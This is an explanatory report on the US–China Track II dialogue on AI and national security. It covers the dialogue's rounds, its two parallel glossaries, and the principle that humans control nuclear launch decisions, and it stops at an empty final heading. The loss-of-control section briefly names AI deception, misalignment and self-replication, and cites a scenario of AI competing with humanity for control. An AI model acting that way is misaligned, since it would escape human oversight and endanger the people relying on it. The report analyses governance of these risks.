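# What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and security has produced

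## The dialogue and what it has made public

The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and National Security is a series of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. CISS prefers "International Security" to "National Security" in the dialogue's name. The talks began with AI in weapons and now cover the dangers of advanced AI in general. The members are scholars, retired officers and former officials, and at least one employee of an AI company has taken part. So far they have held 14 rounds and published lists of definitions, a few statements of principle and some proposals for handling crises.

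### Track II and Track I

Diplomats sort talks between countries by how official they are. Track I talks are between governments, while Track II talks are between people who have no mandate from their governments. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) describes a mix of the two, called Track 1.5.

Track II results don't bind governments because no participant has the authority to commit one. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, initially led the two teams. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) presented the shared understandings as the views of the experts and "not necessarily their respective governments". R. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, argued in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that this unofficial status is an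 advantage. Experts can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability", he said, and officials rarely have time for long studies of their own.

The drawback is that the experts cannot promise anything. When a journalist asked in January 2025 how the two militaries' approaches to AI compare, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the dialogue's scenarios, said that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official (Track I) talks matter because they come with Beijing's approval. Official talks can still achieve little. The first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). IAPS's *International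 AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of unofficial meetings, warns that talks between governments may involve too much negotiation for a frank exchange about safety.

The dialogue is unofficial in that it has no government mandate, but it does have contact with government. Xiao and Zhu (2024) report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Some participants also work for the state. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead in 2021 and 2022, came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University moderated a session in 2024.

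### Origins, leaders and money

Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) gives the participants' fullest account of how the dialogue began. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying about a bilateral dialogue after a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. The first round followed in October.

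Chris Meserole, one of the founders on the Brookings side, gave two reasons for starting the dialogue. The first was the talk at the time of an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had made AI seem to be advancing very fast, and Washington and Beijing had little trust in each other and few ways to discuss it. If each side armed in response to the other, both could end up in a conflict that neither wanted. The second reason was that, in Meserole's reading of nuclear history, useful norms began between two powers and then spread, so starting with the two leading AI powers seemed more promising than starting with everyone. Xiao described the Chinese aim in similar terms, as creating a channel of communication and avoiding misunderstanding. Xiao thought the teams had met their original objectives, though political tension had limited their progress.

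The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, sponsored the dialogue, according to a 2020 column by Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute (*The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*). Later notices mention only Minderoo, as a co-host of the Milan round (CISS, 2023) and a supporter of the Bali round (CISS, 2024). None of these sources gives an amount.

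Minderoo both funds and publicises the dialogue. Its founder, the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, opened the 2025 webinar with a campaign slogan about sparing civilians, and traced the project to a conversation he had with a "very senior leader". The foundation also invited CISS to a roundtable in New York in September 2025, where, according to CISS (2025), Xiao and Edelman presented the dialogue's results to officials from several governments. None of this shows that Minderoo's money influenced the experts' conclusions.

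Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, took over the US delegation from Allen. He spoke at the Milan round in September 2023, and by January 2025 he had led the team for a couple of years. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, was already the US project lead in 2021. On the Chinese side, CISS's deputy directors, Xiao Qian and Chen Qi, closed the 2024 meetings with Kahl.

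### Fourteen rounds

| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | online |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | online |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | online |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | online |
| 7 | between April 2022 and August 2023 | – |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali |
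| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich |

CISS (2022) dates the third round to 31 October 2020, but CISS (2020) published its notice of that meeting on 30 October, so the earlier dates must be right. A CISS notice gives no date for the seventh round but describes it as the meeting where the teams founded their working group on terminology.

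The dialogue has shifted from AI-enabled weapons to broader AI risks. In 2020 the experts discussed which targets and training data should be off limits for these weapons, and how much human supervision the weapons need. At the fifth round, CISS reports, they compared definitions and worked through five hypothetical cases of escalation. The 2024 meeting in Venice covered disinformation and catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to CISS (2024). In Munich in 2026 the main topics were loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or oversee an AI system), the sorting of AI risks into levels, and misuse by non-state actors. The meetings have also grown, from more than 20 participants in October 2021 to over 40 at the fourteenth round, according to CISS (2026).

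There is no public sign of a fifteenth round. In June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the total as 14 rounds in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, and CISS (2026) repeated the figure on 18 August. A round held in the autumn might not have been announced yet, since CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) came out 19 days after the Dubai meeting ended.

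### How the teams work

Fu and Allen wrote in December 2020 that both sides had agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential until then. Meserole, who thought this confidentiality helped, remembered it as lasting a few years, but it lasted about 14 months, and CISS publicly described the third round a few weeks before the quiet period ended. His reasoning is still plausible, because people who know that nobody will quote them can leave their prepared positions. He also credited dinners and side conversations, and thought it lucky that the teams had met in person twice before the pandemic pushed them online.

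Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Meserole most valued those on AI's "failure modes", or the ways such systems go wrong. If each side believes that the other does not understand these flaws and will rush out unsafe weapons, each has a reason to cut corners to keep up. A memo showing that the other side's experts do understand the flaws removes that reason. Meserole believed that the memos had helped to answer people who wanted to deploy military AI quickly, but named no decision that the memos had changed. For the memos to have this effect, the officials who buy and field weapons would also have to read them, or at least hear of them.

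The teams hold their in-person meetings in third countries, except for the first round, which was in Beijing. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article first published in *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (2026) explains that this still matters because researchers worry that taking part in a good-faith technical discussion could cause political trouble for their employers or make their own future travel harder. According to Xiao and Zhu, the organisers jointly decide venues, topics and participants, and kept up two meetings a year even when relations were at their worst. The table only roughly supports that, showing few meetings between April 2022 and September 2023.

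### The public products

In date order, the dialogue and its members have released:

- **December 2020:** paired essays by Fu and Allen in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, on the first three rounds.
- **5 April 2024:** Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), an article by Hass and Kahl.
- **6 April 2024:** CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024).
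- **August 2024:** the first parallel glossaries, which Brookings describes as two lists, one by each team.
- **January 2025:** the public webinar with members of both teams.
- **March 2025:** CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), with each side's definitions of nine terms.
- **January 2026:** a third set of definitions.
- **June 2026:** the CISS report by Xiao and colleagues, five essays by Chinese team members.

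Members of both delegations also wrote Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain* together. It is the only item here with a common text. The others either present each side's views separately or come from one side alone.

The second item came out more than three years after the first. The teams had meant to publish during that time. At the sixth round they agreed to release their outcomes "in due course", and in Milan they planned a report on their joint results. Six months after Milan, the two sides instead published separate statements, a day apart.

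### Two accounts of the same dialogue

Hass and Kahl's article came out less than six weeks before the first Track I talks on AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had endorsed such talks in November 2023, and the two authors wrote as people handing over a project, expecting officials to "pick up the baton" within weeks. They reported, in the Brookings article, four things that the teams had come to share:

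- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, above all with distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm out of scale with the military gain).
- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans, and not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- The teams need a glossary, so that each knows what the other means.

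Allen had already reported the first two in 2020, in almost the same words. Three more years of meetings had added only the nuclear principle and the plan for a glossary to the public list. Hass and Kahl also wrote that the dialogue had shown that experts can "puncture myths" about each other's approach, but they did not name any myths or any points on which the teams still disagreed.

Hass and Kahl also defended the long silence. They wrote that both sides had worked with discretion partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly on these questions. The idea is that experts first find out in private whether a subject can be discussed at all, so that officials take less of a risk when they raise it. Official talks did follow, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since the presidents had other reasons to talk about AI in late 2023.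 Hass and Kahl expected the expert and official talks to inform each other from then on. The rest of the article mostly lists topics for the officials.

CISS published its own account of the same nine rounds the next day. The two texts have surprisingly little in common.

| Subject | Brookings, 5 April 2024 | CISS, 6 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Distinction and proportionality apply | No mention |
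| Human control of weapons | Appropriate oversight or control | No mention |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans make the final decision | No mention |
| Shared worries about AI | Unintended escalation; threats to infrastructure and public safety; deepfakes (as topics for governments) | Unpredictable self-learning systems; biased algorithms; misuse by hackers and terrorists |
| Terminology | First six terms | The same six terms, counts of terms proposed, a working group |
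| Scenarios | No mention | A working group to simulate military uses of AI |
| Relative strength | The US has a "notable lead" | Both are leading AI nations |
| Funders | Berggruen and Minderoo | No mention |
| Chinese team | No names | 17 names, plus a few members who prefer anonymity |

Hass and Kahl mainly reported conclusions, while CISS mainly reported work in progress. Hass and Kahl also wrote with an American audience in mind, since they urge Washington to win allies over to "its vision" of how to manage the risks.

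The gaps on the Chinese side do not all indicate disagreement. CISS's 2020 notice of the third round recorded agreement that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and that humans should supervise AI decisions throughout, which confirms two of the three principles from the Chinese side. The nuclear principle, however, is missing from the interim report, and three weeks later Xiao and Zhu said only, in general terms, that experts on both sides had stressed the role of humans in crisis management. In April 2024, outsiders were therefore relying on the American side's word that the Chinese team had accepted the nuclear principle.

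Nobody outside the dialogue can check such points against a record, because neither organiser has published minutes. The accounts come from members, hosts and funders, and press coverage, such as Zheng's 2020 newspaper report *China-US relations*, repeats what Fu and Allen chose to say in public. The small errors are mostly harmless, like the two dates for the third round or Xiao and Zhu's description of Allen, a Marine, as an admiral. The sources' shared tendency to report good news is harder to correct for. Hass said in the 2026 Brookings podcast that progress had been "very jagged" and that at some meetings there seemed to be none at all, but CISS's notices describe one productive meeting after another and don't indicate which meetings those were.

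## The two glossaries and where their definitions differ

The glossaries are the only product of the dialogue that outsiders can check, by comparing the two teams' definitions. Some pairs of definitions are nearly identical, but others would lead an American and a Chinese official to classify the same weapon differently.

### How the teams compiled the lists

The teams compared definitions well before they published any. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), a researcher at CISS, reported that the experts had exchanged reviews of how Chinese and American scholars define the core AI terms. They mostly agreed but clearly differed on what a few terms cover. Zhu suggested a US-China document on AI terms, modelled on an earlier one for nuclear security.

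Under the method that followed, each side proposes terms, the teams discuss them, and each team publishes its own definitions. By February 2023, according to CISS, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 terms had reached "joint interpretation". CISS did not explain the phrase. It may mean that both sides had agreed to define those terms, since each team went on to publish 26 entries. It can hardly mean that they had agreed on the definitions, because some of the published entries differ widely.

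In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms: lethality, human-machine interaction, autonomy and automation, weapons systems, unmanned systems, and autonomous weapons systems. The terms were published in three batches.

| American list | Chinese list | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2024 | 30 August 2024 | 26 entries on weapons, unmanned platforms, AI technology, command, and relations between people and machines |
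| 15 March 2025 | 22 March 2025 | Nine risk terms, from 20 that the teams had exchanged |
| 20 January 2026 | 20 January 2026 | Loss of control |

The first two lists have the same five headings and almost the same entries in the same order, but their sources differ. The American list in Brookings (2024) draws on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and its doctrine on targeting. Where the government had no suitable definition, the American experts used definitions from think tanks or wrote their own.

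CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) draws on the People's Liberation Army's dictionary, a military encyclopaedia, the national standard on AI terminology and a working paper on autonomous weapons that China submitted to the UN in 2022. The Chinese team's 14 members included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, which is some reason to think the list reflects how the Chinese military uses these words. Neither list is official, though, and Brookings notes that official policy will supersede its definitions.

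People connected with the dialogue have made the two glossaries sound more unified than they are. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Forrest spoke of a "common glossary". Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report on the same event, called it a "shared glossary" that gives both countries' experts a common framework. Brookings' own term, "parallel glossaries", is the accurate one. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues also wrote that each side had issued its three terminology reports separately.

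### Ordinary entries

Many of the differences are small, but even a dull entry can hide one that matters.

| Term | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence |
| Unmanned system | An electro-mechanical system that performs missions with no operator aboard; missiles and rockets don't count | Almost the same wording, without the exclusion |
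| Intelligent weapon | No definition of the weapon, only of "intelligence" in an unmanned system | A weapon whose AI, sensors and automation let it make some decisions and find, track and attack targets; people should keep the ability to intervene |
| Decision point | A place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the nearest idea is the decision a commander takes after receiving orders and judging the situation |
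| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to people | People can clearly understand how the system works, but transparency must not harm national interests |
| Confirming a target | Checking that a planned target still serves the objective, is in the right place and is lawful to attack | The AI system checks the target's identity and confirms that it is lawful to attack |

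The two teams' entries in the last row describe different things. The American experts took theirs from general targeting doctrine, which isn't about AI. The Chinese experts described a chain of steps that an AI system carries out under human supervision.

Translation also adds some differences. The English version of the Chinese list requires that people be able to intervene at any time for an autonomous weapon to be acceptable, while the Chinese original requires that they be able to halt it at any time, which is stricter. The Chinese heading for "meaningful human control" is closer to "purposeful human control".

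### Autonomous weapons

The American team took its definition from Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The Chinese entry contains no equivalent definition. Most of it comes from the 2022 UN working paper, in which China was arguing about what states should ban. China wanted to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five traits:

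- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after it starts.
- It kills automatically, whatever the conditions, the place or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

A drone might circle over an area, search for radar transmitters and dive on the first one it finds, while its crew can call it off by radio. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it picks its own target, but it falls outside the Chinese category of unacceptable weapons because the crew can stop it.

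Without its radio link, the drone could not be stopped by anyone, but it still wouldn't be "unacceptable", because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. It wouldn't be "acceptable" either, because an acceptable weapon must stay under human control throughout. It therefore fits neither of the two classes in the Chinese scheme. Real weapons are much more likely to fall into that gap than into the unacceptable class, since few armies would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that they cannot stop. A ban on the unacceptable class would therefore require armies to give up very little.

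The Chinese experts give reasons for their narrow definition. A reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy plays no part in killing. A weapon that automates only some steps of an attack need not be indiscriminate. They also argue that broad bans could weaken legitimate defence and hinder peaceful use of the same technology.

The American definition is broader but prohibits nothing. The accompanying rule, which Brookings lists under another heading, is flexible and requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Chinese term is narrow and comes with a ban. Both governments could therefore announce support for limits on autonomous weapons and mean almost entirely different weapons.

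### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from scholars, and the Chinese team points out that it isn't an official military term. The American experts took their definition from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The definition has three conditions. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that their action is lawful. Third, the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators are trained.

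In the Chinese version, a person confirms what the weapon is about to do at critical moments, such as when it verifies the target, when it locks on and just before it strikes. The weapon doesn't rely entirely on its own sensors and predictions.

Each version would allow some cases that the other would rule out. An operator might have three seconds to approve each step and press the button every time without understanding what is on the screen. This would meet the Chinese requirement that the operator confirm the strike at every point, but not the American requirement of an informed decision. In another case, a commander who knows that a stretch of desert holds only enemy tanks might send in a well-tested weapon that chooses among them. This could well meet the American conditions, but it would not meet the Chinese ones, because nobody confirms the individual target before the strike.

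The Chinese definition is easier to verify, because a log can record whether somebody pressed the button. The American definition is closer to what people worry about, whether the person understood the decision, but a log can't record that. The Chinese glossary also has an entry on confirming targets, which assigns this task to the AI system. The two Chinese entries are therefore consistent only if a person then confirms what the system has already confirmed.

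### Loss of control

The American glossary defines loss of control in a single sentence, which covers any situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The causes it lists include misalignment (the system pursues aims people did not intend) and a capacity for deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

The Chinese entry, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), runs to several pages and has one author, the military lawyer Li Qiang. Li found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, and so began with the ordinary meaning of control. By Li's definition, people have lost control if an AI system does not operate in line with their intended objectives, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

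The "or" makes Li's definition much wider than the American one. Suppose a program for planning supply routes starts sending fuel to the wrong depots, and the staff switch it off within minutes. This is a loss of control under Li's definition, because the program wasn't doing what the staff intended, but not under the American one, because they could still step in. Two governments that agreed to notify each other of every loss of control would soon be arguing about which incidents count.

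The texts are closer on the more dramatic dangers than they first appear. Li quotes a scenario from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in which AI copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control, and also lists mismatched objectives as a cause. Deception is the only item on the American list with no counterpart in the Chinese entry.

Unlike the American entry, Li's also counts it as loss of control when knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons escapes through AI. Models learn from very broad data that includes the basic theory of such weapons, and extremists could use the models to learn how to design and make them. In such a case the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks, while the state loses control over dangerous knowledge. American specialists would usually call this misuse, which the dialogue treated as a separate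 topic in 2026.

Li then borrows two tests that lawyers use in international law to attribute the acts of fighters to a state that supports them. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the particular act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system".

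The tests give different results for the radar-hunting drone. The state that built the drone and planned its mission has overall control, but it arguably lacks effective control because nobody ordered the attack on that particular radar. By the stricter test, almost every attack by an autonomous weapon would therefore be out of control, even when the weapon works perfectly. A deeper weakness of the analogy is that both tests were made for deciding who is responsible, and a state can be fully responsible for a machine it cannot stop.

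### Catastrophic risk and the other risk terms

The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, though not necessarily for good. It defines an existential risk in the same way, but for the whole world instead of one nation.

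The footnotes lead to *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about US defence planning in the 1960s. Planners used similar percentages to decide how much of the Soviet Union a retaliatory nuclear strike had to be able to destroy. They were measuring deterrence, and those percentages fit AI risk badly. An event that killed 100 million people in China, about 7% of the population, would not reach the population threshold, while one that permanently injured 2,000 people in a country of 10,000 would. A cyberattack that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a week would count as existential even if everyone survived. Most writers on existential risk use "existential" only for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

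Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, has argued that the choice of such words is political. In a September 2025 essay on the CISS website, Dong described the assessment of AI risk as "strategic gamesmanship" and wrote that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes US technology companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

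Controllability is easier to compare, because the Chinese team had already defined it in 2024, under trustworthy AI. The Americans define it as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and outputs. They put the ability to switch the system off under a separate term, governability, which they took from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The Chinese team included supervision, intervention and shutdown in one definition, and added a requirement missing from the American definition of controllability, that a human must bear final responsibility.

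The American list also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Such a crisis can occur without any malfunction if a government's use of military AI leaves governments unsure which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

### What a glossary can achieve

Dong argues that the purpose of the glossaries is to show how the definitions differ. Using meaningful human control as an example, Dong said at the webinar that the teams wanted to see how each country's technological traditions, security culture and sense of risk shape its understanding of AI, not simply to find a consensus definition. Hass agreed that the exercise was never a search for the lowest common denominator.

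This is a good argument for the discussions but a weaker one for the published lists, which rarely explain their definitions. Only a few Chinese entries, such as the one on decision points, include a note that the term fits Chinese usage badly. If the teams worked out why they define human control differently, they have published little of the explanation.

At the webinar, Xiao also found reason for optimism in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, or P5) had published after about ten years of difficult talks. Xiao asked why China and the United States shouldn't be able to agree if the P5 could do so on such sensitive words.

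That glossary also has unofficial roots. In 2008 a committee of American and Chinese scientists published about 1,000 nuclear security terms in Chinese and English. The US National Academies, the scientific body behind the American half of the committee, says that work led to the governments' version. According to the P5's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), the five governments set up a working group in 2011, with China coordinating. The first edition, with 227 entries, came out in 2015 after three meetings in Beijing. The governments agreed in 2019 to continue, and at the end of 2021 they submitted a second edition to the treaty's review conference.

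The precedent shows that scientists' definitions can reach governments within about seven years. But the scientists of 2008 had produced a joint glossary, while the AI teams still have two separate lists. The AI teams may also have the harder subject. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) described the first P5 glossary as focused on technical vocabulary, whereas the AI teams are defining words such as "escalation" and "strategic stability", which governments disagree about for political reasons.

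People also disagreed about the value of the nuclear glossary. WMD Junction's *Coming to Terms with Nuclear Terms* argued for it on the grounds that more nuclear-armed states meant more chances of misinterpretation. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior US arms control diplomat, considered it a necessary step, according to The Diplomat, while others thought it a distraction. Hoell (2019), in *The P5 Process*, quoted an observer who dismissed the five powers' wider talks as public relations.

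The same objection applies with more force to the AI lists, because no government has agreed to any of their definitions. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons is largely a negotiating position, and helping Americans understand it better does not change it. Official status would not entirely solve this. The five governments stated in their first edition that the definitions were not legally or politically binding.

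There is little evidence so far that officials use the AI glossaries. Forrest credited them with the two presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Qi Haotian of Peking University, who worked on the Chinese list, wrote more broadly in the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues that unofficial US-China talks on military AI had had a real effect on policy. Qi gave no example, and said the next goal was to get the results into military decisions. Neither organiser has publicly pointed to a government document that uses either list. The best opportunity to use the glossaries may be the official AI talks that, according to CISS, the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to launch, since negotiators will need to know what the other side means by "control".

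## Agreed limits on military AI and nuclear decisions

The two teams have compared definitions and looked for limits that both militaries could accept. Hass and Kahl reported three principles in 2024: compliance with international law, human oversight of weapons and human control of nuclear use. Only the last appears in matching official texts from both governments.

### From four questions to three principles

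In the 2020 essays by Fu and Allen, Allen listed the four subjects of the first three rounds:

- **Off-limits targets:** whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, perhaps including "AI-free zones".
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how these could prevent unintended escalation.
- **Off-limits data:** what data militaries may use to train weapons, and whether states should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, for example to make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones.
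- **Norm-building:** what part the two countries should play in writing international rules.

The teams agreed most readily on the dangers. Machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected ways, so both sides wanted more testing and more research into explainable AI. They also worried that fast systems could escalate a conflict and that armed groups could get hold of them. Allen then named three points that both teams had affirmed: compliance with international law, appropriate human oversight or control, and further talks.

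Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was out of reach and militaries were almost certain to adopt AI, so applying existing law was more practical. The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by autonomy, from semi-automated through partially, conditionally and highly automated to fully automated. Fu's essay doesn't explain where one level ends and the next begins, or what a person must do at each.

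| Idea in the 2020 essays | Who supported it | In Hass and Kahl's 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons comply with international law | Both teams | Agreed |
| Developers and operators receive training and bear responsibility for compliance | Allen, as a consequence of the first idea | No mention |
| Appropriate human oversight or control | Both teams | Agreed |
| Off-limits targets | A question for discussion | No mention |
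| Limits on training data | A question for discussion; Fu proposed rules on how militaries collect and label data | No mention |
| Five levels of autonomy | Chinese team | No mention |
| Human control of nuclear use | Not in either essay | Agreed |

Some of the missing ideas stayed on the agenda. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Xiao Qian named target identification and training data among the subjects the experts had explored, but reported no agreement on either. The 2024 version keeps only the most general points. It omits even the sentence about training developers and holding them responsible, which gave the legal principle some practical content.

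### What the nuclear principle covers

The nuclear principle that Hass and Kahl reported for Brookings requires people to control the final decision on using nuclear weapons and to bear responsibility for it. This is much narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, NC3 includes facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people, and the wider US command system receives warnings of attack from land, air, sea, space and cyber systems.

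US policy was already broader. In the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi quoted the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. The review commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The table compares the two commitments along a simplified chain of command.

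| Step | What AI might do | Dialogue's principle | 2022 US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: sensors look for an attack | Detect missiles sooner | Not covered | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Assessment: officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine intelligence from many sources | Not covered | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Advice: aides present options | Recommend a response and targets | Not covered | Human in the loop for critical actions |
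| **Decision: a leader orders nuclear use or doesn't** | Decide in the leader's place | **Covered** | Human in the loop |
| Transmission: forces receive the order and carry it out | Relay orders, steer weapons to targets | Not covered | Human in the loop for critical actions |

Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles, rates the attack as 97% certain and recommends one of three responses. The president has six minutes and approves the recommendation. A person has made the final decision, so the principle of human control is satisfied, even if there were no missiles. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, warned in the joint Brookings paper of November 2025 that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight, and wanted states to be able to demonstrate that their human control is real. In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian argued that human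 control over the launch decision alone is not enough, because AI enters the process at many points.

Neither side's experts want to ban AI from all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Sun wrote in the June report that a complete ban is unrealistic and that both countries should also consider the benefits. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" was "profoundly wrong" as a goal, because AI will greatly help early warning. Vaddi said that detecting an attack sooner might give a president more time to think. That benefit depends on the system being accurate, and a false alarm reported with high confidence would be worse than a slower warning.

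The principle is also vague about what counts as control. For example, a system could launch nuclear weapons automatically unless a leader cancelled the attack within ten minutes. The leader would have a veto, but doing nothing would start a nuclear war. Most people would probably say that this violates the principle, but its wording does not settle the matter. A rule that a person must actively authorise any launch would clearly prohibit such a system.

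It is also unclear how far the principle extends after the first launch. McGuire thought a person should clearly make the initial decision, but that leaders would inevitably delegate some later ones. Vaddi imagined a president approving a general plan, after which autonomous weapons would attack their targets without separate approval. The US has no such nuclear weapons now. McGuire would be comfortable with a clear rule against them for the foreseeable future.

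### Proposals to extend it

Sun suggests in the June report that the two governments divide nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks at each one and agree on red lines. They could also bring the principle to the UN, encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and eventually apply it to other strategic weapons. According to Vaddi, Britain and France already adopted versions of the American commitment in 2022, which leaves Russia as the main country to persuade.

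In the joint Brookings paper, Kahl proposes that the US and China pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). If an AI-assisted cyberattack blinded China's warning systems during a crisis, Chinese leaders might think an American nuclear strike was coming and feel pressure to launch first. Human control over the launch decision would not help much, because the people making it would be frightened and badly informed. The pledge would in effect revive the 2020 question about off-limits targets.

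The pledge would be hard to apply, though. Sun notes in the same paper that some satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A military that attacked such a link only to stop conventional missiles would still damage the other side's NC3. The pledge would also be hard to verify, since Kahl himself writes that outsiders can hardly tell which military systems contain AI. Kahl's wording would not cover an attack that used no AI, even though it could cause the same panic. A ban on all peacetime interference with NC3 would be simpler, but harder for either military to accept.

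### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi took up the principle when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same words among the meeting's "common understandings".

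The sentence doesn't mention AI. Its connection to AI comes from its place in each text's paragraph on AI, just before a call for prudence in developing military AI. It leaves out the dialogue's references to a "final" decision and to responsibility. Neither text defines human control or sets up a way to check it.

In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the result an agreement. Vaddi would not call it that, but considered getting the same sentence into both readouts a win in US-China arms control. China had long avoided such commitments. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) treated the statement as a first step, and McGuire said that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

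One objection is that the leaders gave up nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no elected leader could survive proposing to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over such power. Sullivan largely agreed about the present, saying there was no imminent risk of anyone doing this. He thought the danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and said they had to "start somewhere".

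That justifies the Lima agreement as a beginning but doesn't show that it changed anyone's plans. A better reason to rule out automation in advance is that a leader who fears dying in a first strike may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were killed.

### Did the dialogue help bring it about?

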